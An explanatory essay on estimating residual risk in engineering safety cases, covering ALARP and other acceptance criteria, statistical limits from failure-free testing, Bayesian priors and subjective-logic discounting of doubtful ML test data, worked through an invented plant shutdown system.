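# Residual risk in safety cases that mix measurements with expert judgement

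## What a safety case argues and what risk it leaves

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries write one before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or license a design. Many writers call it an assurance case, a name that also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

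The safety case method developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in those sectors used to assure safety by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case therefore has to reach a conclusion about an outcome. A developer can cite compliance with a standard, but must also explain why compliance makes this system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence of this and that some critics see them as a source of false assurance.

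### Claims, evidence and warrants

A claim is a statement in a safety case that is either true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case supports. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines a claim in terms of limits on a property, stated conditions and a period of time. "The pump delivers within 5 percent of the set dose, in hospital use, for ten years" meets this definition, but "The pump is reliable" is too loose.

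Evidence is the material that a safety case's authors offer for a claim, such as a test report or a service record. The warrant is the reason why that evidence, or a set of lower claims, supports the claim above it. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) takes the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and explains it with an example. You hear a knock at the door and conclude that your friend has very likely arrived. To draw that conclusion from the knock, you also need to know that your friend was due at about this time. Cases also contain assumptions, which are statements the authors take as given, for example that the operator will service the sensors every year.

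Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a small example from software testing of how the parts of an argument form a tree. The test records are at the bottom. The claim just above them is the measured result, that the tests exercised the program's structure to a specified degree. The next claim up interprets this result to mean that the software contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault might reactivate. The warrant between these two claims is a theory of how test coverage relates to reachable code. The step also requires that the engineers measured coverage on the code the machine executes, not on the source code. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a sideclaim, and in their experience sideclaims are often the main source of doubt. In a full case, the claim about unreachable code would be one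 of many branches, several levels below the top claim. Engineers often draw these trees in a graphical notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE).

Most steps in such a tree are inductive rather than deductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. The top claim can therefore be false even if a reviewer accepts every item of evidence as genuine.

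### Residual risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, and it is never zero. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and says the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. A claim that a system is "safe enough" therefore needs an acceptance criterion, which sets how much residual risk is tolerable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly treats residual risk as the basis of the safety argument for automated vehicles, because the road-vehicle standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

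Definitions of residual risk differ on whose protective measures they take into account and whether they include hazards that nobody has noticed. Electropedia's entry *residual risk* (2013), part of an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left once the user has added theirs. A machine fitted with a guard at the factory presumably has a lower residual risk once it is in a workshop with trained operators. The IADC Lexicon's entry *residual risk*, from a glossary for the drilling industry, quotes several definitions. An association of oil and gas producers counts only the *assessed* risk that remains, whereas an information security standard adds that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Under the producers' definition, a hazard that the analysts overlooked contributes nothing to the figure. The wider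 definition suits a safety case better because overlooked hazards can still injure people, but it also means that a list of known hazards with a number beside each cannot account for all the residual risk.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how developers of safety-critical systems document what they did about each residual risk, and how a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner can hardly decide well without knowing how large the risk is.

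### The risk, the estimate and the argument

Suppose engineers report that a protective device fails once in 5,000 demands. That figure, combined with how often the device must act and how bad a failure would be, describes the risk the system poses. The engineers' uncertainty about the figure is a separate matter. The true rate might be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000. Their whole argument, including that range, might also be wrong, for instance because they tested an earlier version of the device.

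Two terms from risk analysis help with the first two of these. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world itself, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is really conclusive. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The two usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-term statistics from past records, so their knowledge of the randomness is limited. More records improve that knowledge, but as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes, the variability itself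 remains.

The rate of 1 in 5,000 thus describes chance, because nobody can tell which demand the device will miss, while the range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 reflects limited knowledge of that rate. The distinction is slightly less clear for software, because a program in the same state with the same input ordinarily does the same thing every time, so a fault is either present or absent. Chance still determines which demands arrive, and the limited knowledge is about which of them would trigger a fault.

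Error in the argument is harder to see, because it lies outside the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The flaw may be in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

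A wide error band doesn't protect against this sort of mistake, because the analysts calculated the band within the same argument. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully account for its own unsoundness, since that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed. They note that a small doubt about a calculation barely changes an estimated 10 percent chance of harm, but can substantially change a very low estimate. The estimates in safety cases for dangerous systems tend to be very low.

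Everyday wording can hide what a probability in a safety case refers to. TheSENTENCE "We are 95 percent confident that the device fails no more than once in 1,000 demands" contains two probabilities. The failure rate is part of the claim. The 95 percent could be the output of a statistical method that assumes the test conditions were realistic, or it could be an assessor's own probability that the claim is true, which already allows for the chance that they weren't. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a failure rate in the top claim as internal to the argument and an assessor's belief in the claim as external to it. To interpret a bare percentage in a safety case, a reader needs to know which was meant.

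### Mixed support

Support for a claim comes in three forms. Quantitative evidence is a measurement or a count. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the typical demonstration for software that must act on demand requires it to handle a predetermined number of random demands without failure. Qualitative reasoning is an argument from how a thing works or how people built it, without numbers. For example, a valve that closes by spring needs no power to shut, so a power cut will not hold it open. Expert judgement is a conclusion that people accept because a qualified person or group holds it, where data or a full argument is lacking. An example is a panel of process engineers agreeing that a list of hazards is complete.

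The other two also involve judgement, since someone chose the test conditions and someone decided that the spring was strong enough. *SCAV'18* (2018), the report of a workshop on autonomous vehicles, says that safety cases typically represent what expert committees think the safety measures will most probably achieve, and warns that both the evidence and the reasoning can introduce uncertainty. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes safety cases as a common way to make expert judgement explicit, and treats this as their purpose.

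The measurements, arguments and expert judgements in a safety case have no common unit. A test campaign gives failures per demand, the argument about the spring gives no rate, and a panel's agreement gives at best a degree of belief. Burton and Herd (2023) write in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that because a real assurance argument mixes quantitative evidence with qualitative argument, it is not always obvious "which level of residual risk has in fact been argued". The answer often depends on expert judgement and on well-established chains of argument in safety standards, which are the fixed steps a standard uses to get from a hazard to the conclusion that its risk is acceptable.

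Burton and Herd make this remark while reviewing earlier work, and they don't survey cases to show how common the problem is. Their own analysis shows how it arises. They distinguish between the failure rate that engineers estimate from test samples, which counts every sample equally, and the rate in operation, where some inputs occur far more often than others. For example, a hypothetical camera system might miss 1 pedestrian in 100 at night and 1 in 10,000 by day. If night scenes make up 1 percent of the test set, it would miss about 2 pedestrians in 10,000 in testing. On roads where a fifth of the encounters happen at night, it would miss about 21 in 10,000. The test report would be accurate, but a reader who took its figure as the residual risk would underestimate that risk about tenfold. Burton and Herd expect engineers to close such a gap partly with statistics and partly with qualitative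 argument that their assumptions are appropriate, so the final figure depends in part on reasoning that isn't quantified.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group observes that safety cases usually mix three arguments: that the risk is acceptable, that there is good reason to trust the risk argument, and that the developer conformed to a standard. The result is often long and rambling, and it is hard to see how a given item relates to the risk. The group recommends making three separate but connected arguments. This shows which items bear directly on the risk, but it does not supply a rate for items that lack one.

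### An invented shutdown system

An imaginary industrial plant has an automatic shutdown system that must stop the process whenever the pressure gets too high. Each such occasion is called a demand. The safety case's top claim is that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The developer offers four kinds of support. The system has handled 10,000 simulated demands without a failure. Engineers have checked its code by static analysis, in which a tool inspects the program without running it. The team developed the system to a recognised safety standard, at the integrity level that the standard assigns to such a function. The integrity level sets how rigorous development must be. Finally, the plant's engineers have reviewed the simulated demands and judge them realistic.

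Only the test result is quantified. Static analysis may have caught faults that the simulator would never have triggered, but nobody knows how often those faults would have caused a failure. Conformity to the standard describes how the team worked. The engineers' judgement that the simulator is realistic is not quantified either, yet it justifies applying the test result to the plant. If they are mistaken, the 10,000 successes show only how the system performs in the simulator.

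Readers of the same safety case can disagree about how much residual risk the developer has argued for. One might take the figure from the top claim, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. Another might choose a lower figure because the system has passed 10,000 demands and has a clean development record. A third might choose a higher one because the case gives no figure for the chance that the simulator is misleading.

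## Find the level of risk the top claim promises

The three readers of the shutdown system's safety case reached different figures partly because they looked at different parts of it. The top claim is the place to start because its wording shows whether the developer has committed to a level of risk and, if so, which one.

### Four kinds of claim

Bloomfield and Rushby sort claims into four kinds, according to how much probability they contain. An unconditional claim, such as "the software is correct", contains none. If it is true, the software never departs from its specification, so the failure rate from that cause is zero. The claim gives no failure rate for other causes. For example, if the engineers specified a trip pressure that is too high, correct software will let the vessel burst. The claim also does not establish how often the software would fail if it were incorrect.

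A comparative claim, such as "the new system is no less reliable than the old one", sets a level of risk only if someone has measured the old system. Suppose the plant's previous shutdown system missed 2 of 4,000 demands. The claim then means a failure rate of at most about 1 in 2,000, but this figure is uncertain because it rests on only two failures. Equal reliability also need not mean equal risk. If the new process overheats twice as often, an equally reliable system will miss twice as many demands a year.

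A quantitative claim of the form "reliability is better than x" limits the failure rate. The shutdown system's top claim, a pfd of no more than 1 in 1,000, is of this kind. If there are four demands a year, and a missed shutdown has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a particular operator, that operator's risk of death from this hazard is at most 4 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,500 a year. If the safety case doesn't give the demand rate and the consequences, its author has promised only a failure rate, not a level of risk.

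The last kind of claim adds a stated confidence, such as "95 percent confidence that reliability is better than x". This gives the chance that the limit is wrong, but not how wrong it might be. If it is wrong, the pfd could be 1 in 900 or 1 in 10. Bloomfield and Rushby think assessing belief in such a claim separately would be redundant, because the claim already includes the confidence. That is right only if the 95 percent is an assessor's own probability and not just the output of a statistical method.

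A single case can contain all four kinds of claim. For example, an unconditional claim about the software may appear below a quantitative top claim. Some top claims, such as "the system is acceptably safe to operate", don't seem to fit any of the four kinds, and the level of risk they promise depends entirely on the acceptance criterion.

### ALARP and its limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces acceptance criteria back to three basic ideas. An equity-based criterion gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection, usually in the form of a maximum risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art protection whatever the circumstances. HSE finds fault with each criterion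 used alone. Fixed limits can push analysts towards unrealistic worst cases, weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and a state-of-the-art rule would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

The main criterion in British safety law is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* stresses that the owner is presumed to adopt the measure, so the two sides are not weighed equally. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevented an explosion that could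 kill 150 people.

No formula applies between these extremes. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis offers only rules of thumb, which start from figures that HSE gave to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. So if a guard would prevent harm to workers worth £100,000, an employer might have to fit it even if it cost £300,000. In the great majority of cases, nobody does this calculation, and inspectors instead compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice.

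ALARP therefore does not yield a number. HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, so an old plant and a new one can both satisfy ALARP at quite different levels of risk. The numbers come from a wider framework, which HSE calls the tolerability of risk. It has an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom and a tolerable region between them. For risks of death, HSE publishes these boundaries:

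| Risk | Frequency per year | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of any individual, worker or public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

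HSE describes these as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. Both rates are well below the limit for workers, so an employer who promises only to stay below that limit promises very little.

The operator at the invented plant has a risk of death of up to 1 in 2,500 a year from one hazard alone. That is below the upper limit for workers, but about five times the death rate in farming and 400 times the broadly acceptable level. The risk is therefore in the tolerable region, which does not automatically make it ALARP, so the developer still has to show that it is. The duty to reduce risk continues below the region's lower boundary. Even for a broadly acceptable risk, the law requires any further reduction that is reasonably practicable,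 although HSE would not usually press for one.

The practical meaning of "tolerable" is currently in dispute in the British nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard. The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), complained that the industry had come to interpret the framework too cautiously. It promised an expert panel to define the terms by June 2026 and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate", while leaving the framework itself and the legal dose limits unchanged. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. Anyone who writes "tolerable and ALARP" in a top claim would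 do well to add the figures they mean.

### GAMAB, MEM and positive risk balance

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. It yields a number only where someone has measured the existing system, so it naturally suits a comparative claim. The invented plant's new system would not meet this criterion on its top claim alone, because the old system missed about 1 demand in 2,000 and the claim allows up to 1 in 1,000, twice that rate.

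Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a technical system must not add significantly to the rate at which people die anyway. This gives a numerical limit once someone has chosen the reference death rate and decided what counts as significant. If the reference rate is 1 in 5,000 a year and a single system may add at most a twentieth of that, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. The operator's risk of 1 in 2,500 is forty times higher, even though it is within HSE's limit for workers. The same plant could therefore be "acceptably safe" under one criterion but not another.

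Positive risk balance comes from work on automated vehicles. As described in ISO/TR 4804, an international technical report on automated driving, it includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. Because the comparison is with people, developers can use it where GAMAB fails for lack of a comparable machine. They can derive a numerical target from it if there are good records of how often people cause the same kind of harm. That target can be much easier to meet than one from MEM, since human drivers crash fairly often.

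### Two separate arguments

Kläs and colleagues (2021) reviewed published patterns for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. They found that these patterns do not easily connect low-level measurements to a claim of sufficient safety. Neuron coverage, for instance, measures how much of a neural network the tests activate, but nobody has established what level of coverage is enough. They suspect the difficulty arises because the patterns either leave the acceptance criterion implicit or mix several criteria, which makes it hard to tell which one a given piece of evidence is supposed to satisfy.

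This diagnosis comes from reading a handful of proposals and has not been tested on working safety cases. It does fit the shutdown system. The system's top claim contains a numerical target, but the static analysis and the integrity level mostly support a different claim, that the team took proper care.

Their remedy is to split the argument into two branches just below the top claim. One branch supports the claim that the system meets a probabilistic target at a stated level of confidence. The other supports the claim that the risk is ALARP because the developers took every reasonable measure at each stage of the component's life.

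One example is a mobile robot that carries material around an industrial site. A forklift driver can tell from eye contact or a hand signal that a pedestrian is giving way, and the robot needs an AI component to do the same. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave, and the target is that the component does this in at most one of N cases. Kläs and colleagues leave N open and assume that a developer would derive it from a positive risk balance against human operators. As a possible confidence requirement, they suggest that the chance of the tests approving a component that misses this target should be below 1 in 10,000. This figure does not measure how often the robot errs.

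They illustrate how the two branches relate with a diagram that plots the chance of a dangerous error against the developer's spending. The error rate falls as spending rises, with smaller and smaller gains. At point A it reaches the maximum acceptable rate. At point B another euro buys too little safety to be reasonable, so ALARP no longer requires the developer to go on. Only at point C can the developer show, at the required confidence, that the rate is below the maximum. C is more expensive than A because a component that only just meets the limit cannot convincingly pass a test for being below it, so the developer has to pay for a margin and for the testing to demonstrate it.

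In the diagram, the three points come in the order A, B, C. A developer who stopped at B would have a component that meets the target but could not prove that it does, so here the target determines the spending. If C came before B, the developer would have to continue past C, where the target is proven, to B, where further measures stop being worthwhile.

The split also determines which branch each piece of evidence supports. Work on building and analysing the model supports only the ALARP branch. This work usually has no fixed pass marks, so the developers keep trying improvements as long as they bring a reasonable gain. Final testing supports only the target branch, and needs representative data that nobody used during development. Specification and operation matter to both branches. For example, monitoring the robot at work can reveal that the site has changed too much for the test results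 to still apply.

Sorted this way, the shutdown system's 10,000 simulated demands belong under the target, together with the engineers' judgement that the simulation was realistic. The static analysis and the integrity level go under ALARP. A reader can then no longer use a clean development record as a reason to assume a lower pfd than the one promised. The drawback is that the target branch ignores some relevant information. Bloomfield and Rushby would let static analysis and testing count towards the same claim, since each can remove doubts that the other leaves, and a fault that static analysis rules out can't cause a failure in operation.

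### What each argument misses

Neither branch is enough alone. Kläs and colleagues mention a traffic sign recogniser, state of the art at the time, that might get 1 in 200 stop signs wrong. Its developers may have done everything practicable, but a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other people's right of way. In the diagram, B has come before A, so the developers reach the limit of reasonable spending before the risk is acceptable. Kläs and colleagues leave open whether a developer should then spend more than is reasonably practicable. Under HSE's framework, an activity with a risk above the upper limit should not go ahead unless someone can reduce the risk, barring exceptional reasons.

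Suppose the robot meets its target, but slowing it down near people would halve the remaining collisions at almost no cost. Under the target branch, the developer doesn't have to slow it down. American radiation rules may soon be a real example of a limit with a weaker duty to reduce exposure below it. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to keep its dose limits but replace the requirement to hold exposure below them "as low as reasonably achievable" with a "graded approach" that specifies actions.

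Supporters of the change have a serious complaint about the old duty. The health physicist Emily Caffrey, quoted by Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, considers the duty a fair idea, but says that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter precautions and that the word "reasonable" is ambiguous. The ALARP branch of a safety case has the same ambiguity, and new technology makes it worse. HSE normally decides what is reasonable by looking at good practice, which may not exist for a new technology. The alternative is to compare the cost of each measure with the risk it removes, but for many machine-learning measures nobody knows how much risk that is. Kläs and colleagues concede this, and also that there is little practical experience to support the target. They suggest collecting data in operation to strengthen both branches.

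Even with good evidence, the target and ALARP branches do not combine into one figure. The developer has promised the residual risk stated in the target. A sound ALARP argument gives a reader grounds to think that the developer has not skipped cheap ways to reduce risk, and perhaps that the actual risk is below the target, but it doesn't show how far below.

### Who bears the risk

A single figure for total risk can also hide an unfair distribution of that risk. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level. But HSE reports that some landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money and so put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. Suppose 2 percent of the population lived in such homes and suffered half of the deaths. Their risk would be 25 times the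 average, or about 1 in 60,000, which the national figure would not show.

Positive risk balance is especially open to this objection because it compares averages. A fleet of robots could injure fewer people overall than forklift drivers do, but injure more of the workers whose gestures the AI component recognises poorly, such as those in heavy gloves. These workers may never have agreed to take on more risk so that others could be safer. Safety measures can also shift risk from one group to another. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk. This makes the neighbours safer but puts the operators who change the drums in more danger, and the site's owner has to count that added risk when deciding what is ALARP.

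One remedy is to set a limit for each exposed group as well as for the total, as HSE does when it separates workers from the public. But smaller groups provide less data, and HSE warns that individual limits can lead analysts to overestimate risks and spend disproportionately on them. Someone also has to decide which groups to distinguish, and a developer who doesn't know that gloves matter will not think to list people who wear them as a group.

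## Work out what the measurements support

The top claim is that the shutdown system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, and the only measurement supporting it is a run of 10,000 simulated demands without a failure. Dividing failures by demands would give a pfd of zero, which isn't credible. A more useful figure is an upper limit, the highest pfd at which 10,000 demands without a failure would not be very surprising.

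### The limit from a clean run

Call the true pfd p, and assume that the demands are independent, so that passing one makes the system no more or less likely to pass the next. The chance of passing one demand is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

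The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 10,000 demands the limit is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. A system with a higher pfd would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. The developer needed only 2,995 clean demands to support the promised 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence.

A limit means little without its confidence level, because the same test run supports different limits at different levels of confidence. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which support a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence, below 1 in 2,000 at 90 percent, and below about 1 in 6,700 at 50 percent. A developer can therefore find some level of confidence for any claim. Littlewood asks whether anyone would be happy to fly in an aircraft if the regulator were 0.1 percent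 confident that its control software had met its target.

If the shutdown system had failed once in the 10,000 demands, the 95 percent limit would have been about 0.00047, still within the claim. But that limit is valid only if the developer had decided in advance to run 10,000 demands and tolerate one failure. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending a test after a disappointing result, because this gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. The real probability of wrongly accepting it is then higher than the stated 5 percent. A reviewer should ask how many runs the developer started, as well as how the reported run ended.

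### What the 95 percent means

The calculation assumed a pfd and gave the chance of a clean run. Working out the chance that the pfd is below 0.0003 also requires some idea of how good the system was likely to be before the run, so the result alone doesn't establish that this chance is 95 percent.

Suppose a thousand firms each submit a shutdown system, and 990 of the systems have a pfd of 0.0003 while the other ten never fail. About 49 of the 990 will get through 10,000 test demands without failing, by luck. All ten perfect systems will pass too. Only about one in six of the systems that pass is therefore better than 0.0003, although all of them passed at 95 percent confidence. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the test limits how often an inadequate system gets through, but does not show how good the system is.

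Bayesian statistics answers that question, but the assessor must first assume a prior, which is a probability distribution for the pfd before the test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. If the prior is flat, so that every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that the pfd is below x after n clean demands is 1 − (1 − x)^(n+1). This is the earlier formula with one extra demand, so the pfd has close to a 95 percent probability of being below the 95 percent limit. For 10,000 demands the difference is negligible.

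A flat prior is an odd description of what engineers believe about a shutdown system. It puts the chance that the system fails more than half the time at 50 percent, and the chance that it meets its target of 1 in 1,000 at only 0.1 percent. For failure rates, statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to very low rates. An assessor who switched to it would need about a third less failure-free testing for the same 95 percent, without learning anything new about the system. Betschinske and colleagues recommend keeping the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn earlier experience into a better one.

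The prior can also cover the test equipment. Littlewood describes a model in which the assessor has some doubt about the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each test output was correct. For one set of prior beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure *lowered* the assessor's confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 from 99.6 percent to 66.8 percent. Such a long run without failures suggested that the oracle could not recognise a failure, and in this model a faulty oracle was also a reason to think worse of the system. Littlewood was unsure whether this would happen in practice, but found it hard to rule out. At the invented plant, a simulator would produce a similar run if it recorded a shutdown whenever the system sent the signal, even when the valve would have stuck.

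### Rates too low to test

When engineers count exposure in kilometres or hours instead of demands, the same reasoning gives a required test length of −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is one minus the confidence. A target of one collision per 3.85 million km requires about 11.5 million km without a collision at 95 percent confidence. Betschinske and colleagues find no required confidence level in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, but they report that its example uses 67 percent. At that level the distance falls to about 4.3 million km, while at 99 percent it rises to 17.7 million. A fleet of 100 cars could cover 11.5 million km in a few years, but a change of sensors might force the developer to start again.

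For the most critical systems, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. The usual target for flight control software is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood defends this as a reasonable aim, since an airliner has around 100 such systems and airliners already achieve a rate of about one failure in 10 million hours for the whole aircraft. But showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

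Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites one of them, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, for the conclusion that statistics collected before deployment cannot by themselves give enough assurance that a system meets such strict requirements. In its Bayesian argument, an assessor who starts with a flat prior for the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure can give only even odds that the system will survive another t hours. After a few thousand hours of testing, the assessor can be confident of a billion hours without failure only if they were nearly certain of it before the test began.

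Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the other paper. They also argued that engineers cannot establish by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at very low rates, because that would again take an impossible amount of testing. Independence matters because two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together far more rarely than either does alone, provided their failures are independent.

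Software may still be this reliable. Littlewood cites estimates, made after long use, of about one accident in 10 million hours for each software-based aircraft system. Large programs can be this reliable despite thousands of faults because most of the faults rarely cause failures. In a study of IBM system software, more than 60 percent of the faults each surfaced on average once in 5,000 years of use. Testing cannot find such rare faults in any reasonable time, or show that a new program has no other kind. Civil aviation rules therefore let developers of complex designs claim the required dependability from the thoroughness of their design and checking. The residual risk then depends on the belief that this thoroughness is enough, which nobody has tested statistically.

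The shutdown system's target is modest by comparison, and there the 10,000 demands are plenty if they resemble real ones.

### When the test data are in doubt

Engineers usually test a machine-learning component on data labelled by people, who make mistakes. Someone also has to decide whether the data resemble the conditions of use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use a method called subjective logic to include such doubts when they judge whether a component meets its target.

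In an invented example, a component that recognises pedestrians in camera images must succeed in at least 98 percent of cases. It passed 39,800 tests and failed 200, a success rate of 99.5 percent. A check of 1,000 labels found 3 wrong. The data supplier stated without qualification that the data were 99.5 percent representative. A statistician using only the test results would place the true success rate between about 99.4 and 99.6 percent and conclude that the component meets the requirement.

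Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Uncertainty is 1 with no data and shrinks as results come in. To get a single estimate, the analyst normally adds half of the uncertainty to belief. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, which describes an unknown proportion and gives the analyst an interval for it. With no data, this distribution is the flat prior.

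The analyst then discounts the opinion about the tests by the trust placed in the data. If belief in the labels is 0.995, the analyst keeps 99.5 percent of both the belief and the disbelief in that opinion and moves the rest to uncertainty. Doubt about the labels therefore makes the test results less informative, but doesn't count as evidence of failure. The supplier's figure comes with no counts, so the analyst first has to convert it into an opinion. One way to express a bare 99.5 percent is as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, with half of the uncertainty counted as success.

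| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: 39,800 passes, 200 failures | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | under 0.0001 |
| Labels: 997 right, 3 wrong | 0.9950 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| Representativeness: supplier's 99.5 percent | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Tests after both discounts | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 |

The new estimate is 0.9801 plus half of 0.0150, or 98.76 percent. That is still above the required 98 percent, but the 95 percent interval is now much wider, and its lower end is about 96.3 percent, well below the target. After the discount for doubts, the 40,000 tests leave an uncertainty of 0.0150, the same as about 131 tests would leave without any discount.

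Most of this drop comes from the supplier's figure. If the analyst discounted for the labels alone, the lower end would be about 98.2 percent and the component would meet its target. The result therefore depends on a figure that the supplier gave without any supporting evidence, and the developer would do better to investigate that figure than to run another 40,000 tests.

The result also depends on the discounting rule. Suppose the supplier meant that the test set covers 99.5 percent of what the component will meet in use. Even if the component failed on everything else, and every wrong label had hidden a failure, its success rate would be about 99.5 − 0.5 − 0.3, or 98.7 percent. The component passes under this calculation, which accepts the two percentages as correct, but fails under subjective logic, which treats doubt about the data as a loss of evidence. In their earlier paper, Burton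 and Herd acknowledge that quantitative methods of this kind need reliable confidence values as inputs, and that these values are uncertain and subjective.

The method is still useful for showing how much a single percentage leaves out. Herd and Burton tried it on a traffic sign classifier with a measured recall of 98 percent, meaning that it recognised 98 percent of the relevant signs. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives a cautious estimate of 96 percent, which fell to about 95 percent after Herd and Burton accounted for the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

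### Ways to need less test data

Long test campaigns are expensive, so engineers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer results. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten such methods for driver assistance and automated driving, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. Every reduction in testing depends on an assumption that the developer must then defend.

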